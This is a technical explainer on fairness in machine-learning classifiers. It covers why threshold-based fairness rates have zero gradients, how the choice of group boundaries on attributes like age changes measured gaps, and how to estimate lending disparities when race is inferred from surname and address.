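# Equalising Model Performance Across Groups When the Metric or the Group Boundary Is a Hard Threshold

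## Why gradient descent cannot optimise a fairness rate directly

Fairness-aware classification is the branch of machine learning that studies how models' yes-or-no decisions about people affect different groups. Employers, courts, hospitals and lenders use such models, and *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points to growing evidence that they can systematically disadvantage people of a particular gender, race or ethnicity. Researchers mostly measure the problem with rates, meaning proportions of decisions, such as the share of women who get a loan. A gap is the difference between two groups in the same rate.

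The obvious approach of adding the performance gap between groups to the training loss fails because of how gradient descent works.

### From score to decision

A lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. A simple model multiplies each feature of an applicant (income, years in work) by a weight, then adds the results and a constant $b$ to get a score, $s = w \cdot x + b$. A neural network computes its score in more steps, but the rest of the explanation applies to both. The logistic function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, then turns the score into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. Scores of −3, 0 and 3 become probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95.

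Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. The usual choice is the log loss, or cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ for an applicant who repaid and $-\log(1-p)$ for one who did not. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that give how fast the loss changes with that weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way downhill, recomputes the slopes, and repeats this many times. In the introductory lecture *Training a Classifier*, Grosse derives the slope as $(p - y)\,x_j$, where $y$ is 1 for a repayer and 0 otherwise, and $x_j$ is the feature that the weight multiplies.

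Suppose an applicant who repaid has a score of −1, which gives a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. Raising the score by 0.1 lowers the loss to 1.24 without changing the decision, and gradient descent works by accumulating small improvements like this. The size of the slope also matters. Grosse compares the log loss with squared error for a repayer whose score is −5, a confident mistake. Under squared error, the slope with respect to the score is about −0.0066, so the worst mistakes hardly affect training. Under the log loss, it is about −0.99.

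The lender still has to say yes or no, so it sets a decision threshold and says yes to scores above it. A threshold of 0 on the score is the same as a threshold of 0.5 on the probability. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that assigns two emails probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5 both go to the spam folder, and with a threshold of 0.95 only the first does. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, so an organisation may well choose it after training or change it later.

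### Rates, and the criteria that compare them

The running example has eight applicants. The four in group A have scores 1, 1, 1 and −3, and the four in group B have scores −1, −1, −1 and 3. The decision threshold is 0, so applicants with positive scores are selected. The selection rate is the share of a group that is selected, which is 75% in A and 25% in B.

Other rates depend on which applicants would have repaid. Suppose two applicants in each group would have repaid. In A, they are two of the three applicants with a score of 1. In B, they are the applicant with a score of 3 and one of those with a score of −1. The true positive rate is the share of repayers who are approved, and the false positive rate is the share of non-repayers who are approved. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct.

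| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 50 points |
| True positive rate | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 50 points |
| False positive rate | 1 of 2 (50%) | 0 of 2 (0%) | 50 points |
| Accuracy | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0 |

Demographic parity is the condition that groups have equal selection rates. Few people insist on exact equality. It generally conflicts with accuracy, as Song and colleagues note, and nobody can guarantee it on finite data. Practitioners instead set a tolerance on the difference between the rates or on their ratio. The ratio here is one third. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, mentions a floor of 0.8 for the ratio, which some authors connect with the "80 percent rule" in discussions of discrimination law.

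Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made two objections to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect predictor. If three of four people in A and one of four in B would repay, a lender with perfect foresight would approve 75% of A and 25% of B, which violates the condition. Their alternative, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates, meaning that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires equal false positive rates. A perfect predictor satisfies both equal opportunity and equalised odds.

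Both, however, depend on recorded outcomes. The textbook chapter warns that these records often reflect existing inequality, and that equal error rates measured against a bad record do no good. In lending, the record is also incomplete, because a lender does not find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

Worst-group performance is the result, usually the accuracy, for whichever group fares worst. People track it because a good average can hide failures in the weakest group, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, so that most waterbirds in the training set appeared over water and only 56 of 4,795 images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. *ProME* (2026), a method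 for data without group labels, uses the measure for the same reason.

A model can do well on one criterion and badly on others. In the table, accuracy is the same in both groups, so a lender that checked only worst-group accuracy would find nothing wrong with a model that misses demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds by 50 points.

### The zero gradient

Adding 0.1 to all eight scores gives group A 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and −2.9, and group B −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 and 3.1. No score crosses 0, so the selection rates are still 75% and 25%. Subtracting 0.1 doesn't change the rates either. The slope of each rate is the change in the rate divided by the change in the scores, so it is zero.

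Larger shifts do change the rates, but in jumps:

| Amount added to every score | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 or less | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| above −3, up to −1 | 0% | 25% | −25 points |
| above −1, up to 1 | 75% | 25% | +50 points |
| above 1, up to 3 | 75% | 100% | −25 points |
| above 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gap is flat except at four points, −3, −1, 1 and 3, where it jumps and has no slope. This is what the technical literature means when it describes a gradient as "zero almost everywhere". Shifting everyone's scores together closes the gap only when the lender refuses everybody or approves everybody. It would be better for one person in A to drop below 0 and one in B to rise above it, which would give both groups a rate of 50%. But raising an applicant in B from −1 to −0.01 leaves the gap at exactly 50 points. Gradient descent therefore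 lacks what Grosse calls "getting warmer", a signal that a change is going the right way before it has reached its goal.

In symbols, the selection rate of a group with $n$ members and decision threshold $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[s_i > t],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To find the slope of the rate with respect to a weight, the chain rule multiplies the slope of the indicator by the slope of the score. The score responds smoothly to the weights. The indicator has slope zero wherever $s_i \neq t$, so every term in the sum is zero, however large or clever the network that produced the scores.

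Suppose the lender minimises the log loss plus $\lambda$ times the gap, where $\lambda$ is a penalty weight. The gap contributes zero to the gradient, so each update is the same as it would be without the penalty, however large $\lambda$ is. The selection rates will still change during training, because the log loss moves the scores, but the penalty does nothing to bring them closer together. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) concluded more generally, in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, that a gradient-based method cannot be expected to succeed on any constraint that counts decisions.

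More data makes each step of the staircase smaller, but even with a million applicants the slope between steps is exactly zero. An infinite population with smoothly spread scores would have a true slope, which depends on the density of people at the threshold, but a finite sample almost never has anyone exactly there.

Switching to another common fairness criterion does not help. In *fairret*, a software framework for fairness penalties, Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) wrote eight common fairness definitions, including demographic parity and equal opportunity, as a ratio of two averages over a group, with the hard decision inside the ratio. For equal opportunity, the ratio is approved repayers over all repayers. For predictive parity, which compares how often a positive decision is correct, the decision appears in the denominator as well. All eight definitions have the indicator's zero slope,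 and so does worst-group accuracy, which also counts right and wrong decisions.

The difficulty comes from hard decisions rather than from fairness itself. *FairGBM* (2022), which adds fairness constraints to a method that builds its model from many small decision trees, notes that the common fairness measures are already differentiable when a model predicts a quantity instead of a class. Similarly, the layers in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) can enforce fairness conditions on expected values inside a neural network, but the indicator in demographic parity invalidates the mathematics they depend on.

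Other kinds of algorithm can optimise the counts directly. Mixed-integer programming searches over the discrete decisions, but Song and colleagues report that it requires heavy computation and scales poorly to large datasets. Reinforcement learning can minimise classification error directly, though Grosse calls it "nowhere near as efficient as gradient descent". One could also change each weight by a finite amount and recount the decisions, but that takes at least one recount per weight for every update, and modern networks have millions of weights or more. The zero gradient is therefore a serious practical barrier, since almost all large models learn by gradient descent.

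### Three different cuts

A fairness measurement has three hard cuts, which people easily confuse. One is the decision threshold, and the other two determine who belongs to which group.

A group boundary is a threshold on a continuous attribute, such as age. Suppose group A is everyone under 40 and group B is everyone else. One of the approved applicants in A is 39. If an analyst moves the boundary to 39, this person joins B. The selection rate in A falls from three of four (75%) to two of three (67%), and the rate in B rises from one of four (25%) to two of five (40%). The gap shrinks from 50 points to 27, although no score or decision has changed. The textbook chapter warns that groupings can themselves cause harm if they are too coarse, too fine, misleading or inaccurate.

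Analysts use a membership threshold when nobody has recorded the group. Lenders, for example, often do not know an applicant's race, and an analyst may have only a membership probability, an estimate of the chance that a person belongs to a group. The analyst counts the person as a member if that probability is above the membership threshold. Suppose one of the refused applicants in B has a 60% chance of belonging to B and a 40% chance of belonging to A. With a threshold of 0.5, this person counts in B. With a threshold of 0.7, the person counts in neither group, so the selection rate in B becomes one in three and the gap falls to 42 points.

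Only the decision threshold causes the zero gradient, because group labels are normally fixed before training and changing the model's weights does not alter anybody's age or membership probability. The group boundary and the membership threshold cause other problems, because they affect what the measured gap means and how far it jumps when somebody moves the cut. The decision threshold can cause these problems too. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) points out that a gap of zero at one decision threshold does not guarantee demographic parity at another.

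### Ways round the problem

Practitioners have five main responses. They can balance the training loss across groups, since the loss does have a gradient, and hope that the rates follow. They can replace the hard decision with a smooth surrogate such as the logistic curve, which Song and colleagues describe as the dominant approach. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "surrogate-fairness gap" for the resulting discrepancy. Practitioners can also keep the exact rate as a constraint and use it only to set the penalty weights, which requires counting decisions but no gradient, as in the proxy-Lagrangian method of Cotter and colleagues. They can use soft group membership, which counts a person in several groups with weights that sum to 1 and so avoids the jumps caused by the group boundary and the membership threshold.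 Or they can leave the trained model alone and choose a separate decision threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues proposed.

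## Drawing a group boundary on a continuous attribute

All five responses start from groups that are already defined. Age, income and skin tone vary continuously, so someone must first choose one or more group boundaries.

### Who picks the cut

The law sometimes sets the boundary. In the United States, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over, so an employer has an obvious reason to compare applicants on either side of 40. According to *Algorithmic Fairness*, an online textbook, US lenders may use age in a credit scoring model as long as this does not disadvantage applicants aged 62 or older. A legal boundary determines who can claim protection, but legislators did not choose it to match the age at which a particular model starts treating people differently, so the two ages may differ.

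Elsewhere, researchers mostly set group boundaries by convention. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) divides ages from 17 to 80 into six bands, starting with 17–25 ("Youth"). *Fair Forests* (2017) splits a set of hospital patients at age 65, while *FairContrast* (2025) uses nine age categories for the same data. A later section covers police face matching, where error rates are also broken down by age band.

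Researchers habitually use only two groups partly because of the methods available to them. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, designed their methods for an attribute with two values, so they split a numerical measure of the share of Black residents in US communities at 0.06. According to *Fair Forests*, researchers made age binary because earlier methods could not handle a continuous attribute, and later studies did the same to keep their results comparable.

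### The age-25 boundary in the German credit data

The German credit data, one of the most popular test sets in the field, show how a cutoff can stay in use after the reason for it is gone. The data describe 1,000 people who applied for loans at a regional bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that the sample leaves out everyone the bank refused and that the standard documentation has many mistakes. Researchers usually compare people up to about 25 with everyone older. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) counts 190 people in the younger group and 810 in the older one.

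The boundary comes from Kamiran and Calders's 2009 paper, *Classifying without Discriminating*. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) reports that they compared the share of good credit outcomes above and below different thresholds and found the largest difference at 25.

Choosing the age cutoff with the largest difference makes sense if the aim is to find out whether age matters at all, but it tends to exaggerate the gap. About 70% of the applicants are good risks, so a comparison of 190 people with 810 has a standard error of roughly 3.7 percentage points. If the true gap were the same at 23, 25 and 27, the largest measured gap would be largest only by chance, and on average it would be too big. The largest gap may also fall at a different age for another lender than it does in German loans from the 1970s.

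Other studies have nevertheless adopted 25 as the cutoff. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* applies it to seven credit data sets, although the finding behind it came from one. It also cites the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as a reason to examine age, but the age that the credit rules single out is 62. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) keeps 25 for a second set of consumer loans, explicitly for comparability with other studies. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) instead divides the German applicants into four bands (under 30, 30–40, 40–50 and over 50), so a 27-year-old who would be in the older group in most studies is in its youngest group.

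Researchers disagree on which side of the line a 25-year-old falls. AIF360, a widely used open-source fairness toolkit, has two functions for loading the data. One puts 25-year-olds in the disadvantaged group and the other puts them in the advantaged group, though the documentation of both cites the 2009 paper. An earlier version of the first function put them in the advantaged group too. Two analysts using the same toolkit can therefore get different gaps from identical decisions.

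### One set of decisions, three gaps

Suppose a lender has 400 applicants, 100 in each of four age bands. It approves 60% of those aged 25–34 and 45–64, but only 40% of those aged 35–39 and 40–44.

| Group boundary | Younger group approved | Older group approved | Gap (younger minus older) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 140 of 300 (46.7%) | +13.3 points |
| 40 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0 |
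| 45 | 140 of 300 (46.7%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | −13.3 points |

An analyst who splits people at age 35 would conclude that the lender favours the young, and one who splits them at 45 would conclude the opposite. A split at 40 puts half of the disadvantaged people on each side, so the gap disappears. If these were hiring decisions, an analyst following the law would split at 40 and miss the problem.

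Separating the 35–44s from everyone else takes two boundaries. Many narrow bands would provide them, but each band would hold fewer people, so its approval rate would be noisier. With 100 people in a band, the standard error of an approval rate is about 5 points, small enough to make a 20-point difference visible. With one band per year of age, the youngest bands would hold about 10 people each, and the standard error would be about 15 points. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) warns that standard audits of small groups often report violations that are essentially noise.

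Finer slicing alone can also increase the measured gap. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) tests this with bins on the model's predictions rather than on the attribute. As the number of bins rose from 20 to 50 to 100, the measured differences between groups grew, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. An analyst can therefore compare two models on the same bins, but a fixed tolerance means little unless the bins are also specified.

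### Letting the data choose the boundaries

The search for the largest gap has a more careful modern version. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, choose the boundaries that maximise

$$\sum_{k} \pi_k\,(r_k - r)^2,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of people in group $k$, $r_k$ is the group's selection rate and $r$ is the rate for everyone. With two groups this equals $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the squared gap, where $\pi$ is the share of people in one of them. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is largest when the groups are the same size, which discourages the method from picking out a tiny group with an extreme rate.

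In the lending example, a boundary at 40 scores 0, and boundaries at 35 and 45 each score 0.0033. With three groups, the best boundaries are 35 and 45, which together score 0.01 and isolate the disadvantaged people. The method finds this split only if the analyst specifies three groups rather than two.

Shilova and colleagues' algorithm, FairGroups, tries every combination of boundaries on a fine grid. They also tested a quicker method, which slices the attribute thinly and clusters slices with similar rates, but it is reliable only when the rate rises or falls steadily with the attribute. In the lending example, it would group 25–34-year-olds with 45–64-year-olds because both have a rate of 60%.

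Shilova and colleagues tested the idea on skin tone, which researchers often record on the six-category Fitzpatrick scale. Human annotators often assign the categories, and their choices can depend on their cultural background. The team instead used a proprietary algorithm to estimate skin colour from photographs, calculated an angle from its lightness and yellowness, and divided that angle at fixed thresholds into the six Fitzpatrick groups. They then trained a network on 84,602 photographs of women from CelebA, a set of celebrity pictures, to predict whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive". They chose this label for illustration and acknowledge that it is biased.

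The default cuts missed a disadvantaged group. When skin tone was divided by both lightness and hue, one of the four conventional groups had a rate close to the average. FairGroups drew the corresponding group differently and found a rate about 20 points below average. The difference in grouping also mattered for correcting the model. Shilova and colleagues adjusted the scores so that every group had a similar distribution, then measured how strongly the predictions still depended on skin tone using maximal correlation, which does not require groups.

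| Groups used for the correction | Dependence on skin tone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.126 | 79.3% |
| Six Fitzpatrick groups | 0.095 | 78.2% |
| Six groups chosen by FairGroups | 0.039 | 78.1% |

Since the measure uses neither set of cuts, it does not favour FairGroups by construction. The gain comes from placing the same number of boundaries better, with almost no additional loss of accuracy.

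Choosing boundaries to maximise a disparity can exaggerate it here too, but the result seems fairly stable. Boundaries chosen on CelebA scored 0.090 on a second set of 26,906 photographs, compared with 0.093 for boundaries chosen on that second set and 0.079 for the Fitzpatrick boundaries. However, both sets are large, and the same network made the predictions for both. A lender with only 1,000 applicants should choose the boundaries on one half of the data and measure the gap on the other.

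When a model uses income bands as an input, badly chosen bands can amplify bias. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025) uses the data to look for cuts that give every band the same mix of groups, or nearly the same where an exact match is impractical.

### Softening the boundary

A hard boundary treats a 39-year-old and a 41-year-old as complete opposites. A soft boundary gives everyone a partial membership of the older group,

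$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{age} - 40}{h}\right),$$

and the remaining $1-w$ goes to the younger group. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the previous section, and $h$ sets how gradual the change is. With $h = 2$, a 39-year-old has a weight of 0.38 in the older group and a 41-year-old has 0.62. The approval rate of the older group becomes $\sum_i w_i d_i / \sum_i w_i$, where $d_i$ is 1 for an approved applicant and 0 otherwise. The younger group's rate uses $1-w_i$ in the same way. A model can also train with these fractional weights, which a later section explains.

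The soft version removes the jumps. If the analyst moves the boundary from 40 to 39, the weight of a 39-year-old rises from 0.38 to 0.50, whereas a hard boundary would move that person from one group to the other.

But it does not fix a badly placed boundary. The logistic curve is symmetric, so $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, and a 38-year-old has the same weight in the older group as a 42-year-old has in the younger one. If ages are spread evenly within each band, the 200 people between 35 and 44 contribute the equivalent of 100 people to each soft group, at an approval rate of 40%. People in the outer bands count almost entirely towards their own group, since a 30-year-old has a weight of only 0.007 in the older group. Each soft group is then an equal mix of people with a 40% rate and people with a 60% rate, so both rates are about 50% and the gap is still almost zero. It is not exactly zero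 because the 45–64 band covers more years than the 25–34 band, but it is less than 0.1 points.

Softening the boundary can weaken a signal that a hard boundary would reveal. With a hard cut at 35, the younger group was 13.3 points ahead. With a soft boundary at 35 and $h = 2$, its lead is about 7 points, because each group now includes part of the other.

### Measures that need no boundary

Instead of dividing people into groups, one can ask how much the approval rate varies with age. Jiang and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2022 under the name generalised demographic parity. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) gives the formula for an attribute scaled to run from 0 to 1:

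$$\Delta_{\text{GDP}} = \int_0^1 \left| m(a) - m_{\text{avg}} \right| p(a)\, da.$$

Here $m(a)$ is the average prediction for people with attribute value $a$, $m_{\text{avg}}$ is the average for everyone and $p(a)$ is the density of people at $a$. In the lending example, every band is 10 points above or below the overall rate of 50%, so the measure is 10 points. It detects the disadvantage of the 35–44s that the cut at 40 missed. The measure is on a different scale from an ordinary gap, since for two groups of equal size it is half the gap.

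$m(a)$ is hard to estimate because few applicants have exactly the same age. The usual solution is kernel smoothing, which averages over people of similar ages and gives closer ages more weight. The analyst has to choose how wide an age range to average over. If the range is so wide that everyone counts equally, $m(a)$ is 50% at every age and the measure is zero. If it is so narrow that each estimate uses only one person, $m(a)$ is either 0% or 100%, and the measure is 50 points even when age is irrelevant. Smoothing also becomes impractical when the attribute has many dimensions, as *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) points out.

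Maximal correlation, the measure in Shilova and colleagues' test, looks for any kind of dependence at all. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, proposed it as a way to cover attributes such as financial status "without thresholds effects". The definition is

$$\text{HGR}(U,V) = \sup_{f,g}\ \rho\big(f(U),\, g(V)\big),$$

where $U$ is the attribute, $V$ is the prediction and $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The functions $f$ and $g$ can transform the two variables in any way that makes the correlation as large as possible (HGR stands for Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi). The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 only if the attribute and the prediction are independent.

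In the lending example, the ordinary correlation between age and approval is only about 0.03, because the approval rate falls and then rises again with age. If $f$ is 1 for people in the outer bands and 0 for people in the middle bands, the correlation rises to 0.2, the maximum.

A search over all possible functions is too slow for training, so Mary and colleagues penalise an upper bound. This is the chi-squared divergence, which compares how often each combination of age and decision occurs with how often it would occur if the two were independent. In the example it is 0.04, and its square root is 0.2, so here the bound is exact. The penalty has a gradient and works on small batches of data, both of which are needed to train neural networks. When Mary and colleagues predicted crime rates in US communities, the penalty reduced dependence on a continuous attribute, and a neural network lost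 less accuracy than a linear model did. The penalty worked less well on small data sets. On the German credit data, with a two-valued attribute, it reduced the gap in true positive rates from 47 points to 25, while an older method reduced it to 5 points at the same 73% accuracy.

Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, raised three objections to maximal correlation:

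- It can overfit. If all 400 applicants have different birth dates, $f$ can simply assign each date the decision that its owner received, and the correlation is 1 even if the lender ignored age. Practical versions prevent this by limiting $f$ and $g$, through bins and a smoothing width or through the design of a neural network, and the result then depends on those details.
- It reacts to more than averages. If predictions are more spread out for older people but have the same mean, the measure is above zero, although an auditor may care only about the mean.
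- It ignores scale. Halving every difference in predicted loan amounts between ages leaves the correlation unchanged.

Their alternative measures how well a function the analyst specifies can predict the outcome from the attribute. For a straight line, the measure is $|\text{cov}(a, y)/\text{var}(a)|$, where $y$ is the outcome, and for a two-valued attribute it matches an established measure of disparate impact. This measure is easy to interpret, but a straight line is the wrong shape for the lending example, where it shows a change of only 0.13 points per year of age. The analyst would have to allow a curve, which means guessing the shape of the unfairness in advance, much as choosing a boundary does.

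*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that nobody knows how to estimate maximal correlation accurately for continuous attributes, and that Jiang and colleagues proposed generalised demographic parity to avoid this problem. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) adds that the amount of computation can also become a problem, depending on the measure and its settings.

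Neither measure shows an auditor who is worse off. Shilova and colleagues make this objection to maximal correlation, and generalised demographic parity is also a single number, although a plot of $m(a)$ against age would show the dip between 35 and 44. Both measures leave the decision threshold in place. If $m(a)$ averages hard decisions, its gradient is zero, as for any other rate. If it averages scores, training can reduce the measure, but groups with equal average scores can still have different approval rates once the lender applies a threshold.

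## Measuring a gap when group membership is only a probability

The previous section assumed that the lender knows every applicant's age. Lenders often do not know an applicant's race, because the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids them to ask about it, with mortgages as the main exception. Regulators still have to check whether car lenders and credit card issuers treat racial groups differently, so they estimate each borrower's race. California does not collect race when people register to vote, so *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles, also had to estimate it.

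### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Elliott and colleagues developed for research on health care. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone in the census who has the person's surname, then updates those shares using the person's address:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{name}, \text{area}) = \frac{P(\text{race} \mid \text{name})\; P(\text{area} \mid \text{race})}{\sum_{\text{all races}} P(\text{race} \mid \text{name})\; P(\text{area} \mid \text{race})}$$

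The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, uses an example in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) to show how to estimate race from surname and address. Of all Americans called Smith, 22.2% are Black and 73.4% are white. About 6.0% of Black Americans and 7.9% of white Americans live in California. Multiplying each group's surname share by its area share, then dividing by the sum of these products across all six census categories, gives a Smith in California a 16.6% chance of being Black and a 72.0% chance of being white. In practice the CFPB uses much smaller areas than a state, usually a block group, which makes the address far more informative.

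The formula assumes that surname and address are independent within each race. In the CFPB's example, it would go wrong if Black people called Jones preferred a certain neighbourhood more than other Black people do.

The CFPB tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applications with self-reported race. In 95% of random pairs of one Black and one non-Black applicant, the Black applicant had the higher estimated probability of being Black. The equivalent figure for American Indians was only 68%. A method can rank applicants well and still miscount them. Adding up everyone's probability of being Black gave 14,262 Black applicants, 20% more than the 11,871 who reported being Black. The CFPB says this is probably because the census describes all adults, whereas mortgage applicants are disproportionately white. The probabilities were therefore not calibrated for this population, meaning that they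 did not match the actual share of members. For example, only 44% of the 1,680 applicants with a 50–60% chance of being Black were Black.

### Two ways to count uncertain members

Let $p_{iu}$ be the membership probability of person $i$ in group $u$, and let $d_i$ mark approvals with a 1, as before. The thresholded estimator applies a membership threshold $q$ of at least 0.5 and calculates an ordinary approval rate for the people above it:

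$$\hat\mu_q(u) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_{iu} > q]\, d_i}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_{iu} > q]}.$$

Anyone who does not exceed $q$ for any group drops out of the calculation.

With a threshold of 80%, the CFPB would have counted 8,314 Hispanic applicants in its mortgage data, 25% fewer than the 11,073 who reported being Hispanic. Baines and Courchane (2014), in *Fair Lending*, ran a similar test on about 292,000 mortgage applications for a trade association of finance companies. At 80%, BISG found only 24% of the Black applicants. At 50%, it found 48%, but 44% of the people it labelled Black were not Black. BISG missed more Black and Hispanic applicants as incomes and credit scores rose, and in areas where less than 10% of residents were Black, an 80% threshold missed 98% of the Black applicants. The applicants it labels Black are therefore poorer than Black applicants in general, and an approval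 rate based on them is likely to be too low.

The weighted estimator keeps everybody and uses the formula for the soft age boundary, with membership probabilities as the weights:

$$\hat\mu_W(u) = \frac{\sum_i p_{iu}\, d_i}{\sum_i p_{iu}}.$$

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, proposed it as an alternative to thresholding and worked out when each estimator goes wrong. (Their printed formula uses the probability of the same group in both averages, which would make every gap zero and is evidently a misprint.)

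### Two lending examples

Chen and colleagues imagine a town with a high-income and a low-income neighbourhood of 100 applicants each. The high-income neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the low-income neighbourhood has 30 from A and 70 from B. An analyst who knows only where people live gives everyone in the high-income neighbourhood a 70% chance of belonging to A, and everyone in the low-income neighbourhood a 30% chance.

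In the first example, the lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and no one in the low-income one. It approves 70 of the 100 members of A and 30 of the 100 members of B, so the true gap is 40 points. With $q = 0.5$, the thresholded estimator treats everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as A and everyone in the low-income neighbourhood as B, so its estimated gap is 100 points. The weighted estimator gives A a rate of $0.7 \times 100\% + 0.3 \times 0\% = 70\%$ and B a rate of 30%, so its estimated gap is 40 points, which is correct.

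In the second example, the lender favours B slightly within each neighbourhood:

| Neighbourhood | Approved in A | Approved in B | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 49 of 70 (70%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 73 of 100 |
| Low income | 6 of 30 (20%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 27 of 100 |

A still does better overall, with 55 approvals against 45, because more of its members live in the high-income neighbourhood. The true gap is therefore 10 points. The thresholded estimate is $73 - 27 = 46$ points. The weighted estimate is $0.7 \times 73 + 0.3 \times 27 = 59.2\%$ for A and $0.3 \times 73 + 0.7 \times 27 = 40.8\%$ for B, a gap of 18.4 points. This is much closer, but still nearly twice the true gap.

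### Where the errors come from

The thresholded estimator makes two mistakes for each group: it includes people who do not belong and leaves out people who do. Chen and colleagues' formula for its bias, in large samples, simplifies to

$$\hat\mu_q(u) - \mu(u) = W_u\,\Delta_1(u) - M_u\,\Delta_2(u),$$

where $\mu(u)$ is the true rate, $W_u$ is the share of the people labelled $u$ who belong to the other group, and $M_u$ is the share of true members whom the threshold misses. $\Delta_1$ is how much higher the approval rate is among the wrongly included than among the correctly labelled members, and $\Delta_2$ is the same comparison for the missed members.

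For group A in the second example, 30% of the people labelled A are really in B, and the lender approves them 10 points more often than their A neighbours. This adds 3 points to A's estimated rate. The threshold also misses the 30% of A who live in the low-income neighbourhood. Their approval rate is 50 points lower, so leaving them out adds another 15 points. The same two errors lower B's estimated rate by 18 points. Missed members account for 30 of the 36 points by which the gap is exaggerated, so the main problem is that people who live among the other group have different outcomes from people who live among their own.

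The weighted estimator has only one source of bias. In large samples,

$$\hat\mu_W(u) - \mu(u) = -\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{1}[G=u],\, d \mid Z)\big]}{P(G=u)},$$

where $G$ is the person's true group and $Z$ is the information behind the membership probability, here the neighbourhood. The covariance is positive when members of $u$ get more approvals than other people with the same $Z$. With two groups, it equals the two groups' shares of the neighbourhood multiplied together, times the difference in their approval rates. In the second example that is $0.7 \times 0.3 \times (-0.1) = -0.021$ in both neighbourhoods. Dividing by A's share of all applicants, 0.5, and reversing the sign gives $+4.2$ points, which is exactly the difference between 59.2% and 55%.

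The weighted estimator is therefore right when the lender treats neighbours alike, as in the first example. If the lender instead favoured A by 10 points in each neighbourhood, the same calculation gives a weighted gap that is 8.4 points too small. The estimator thus understates the gap when a lender discriminates directly between otherwise similar neighbours, which is what fair-lending auditors most want to find.

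The covariance is zero, however, if a model's decision depends only on information in $Z$, because two people with the same $Z$ then always get the same decision. An auditor who can estimate membership from all the model's inputs can therefore use the weighted estimator without this bias, but surname and address alone rarely cover all those inputs.

### The test on mortgage data

Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that record the applicant's true race. The public data omit surnames, so the team used the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract (a small area) as the membership probability.

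The thresholded estimator got the approval rate of white applicants about right but underestimated the rates of Black and Hispanic applicants, so it exaggerated the gaps. The exaggeration depended strongly on the threshold $q$. It grew as $q$ rose from 0.5 to 0.9, while the share of applicants the method could not classify went from 6.5% to 63%. The weighted estimator understated the same gaps, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

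Chen and colleagues warn against relying on a low threshold, even though it looks better in these results. At $q = 0.5$, errors from wrongly including people partly cancelled errors from missing others, but the two may not balance in the same way in another set of loans. Without the true labels, an analyst cannot tell which threshold is best. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who live in more mixed areas, the thresholded estimate was sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

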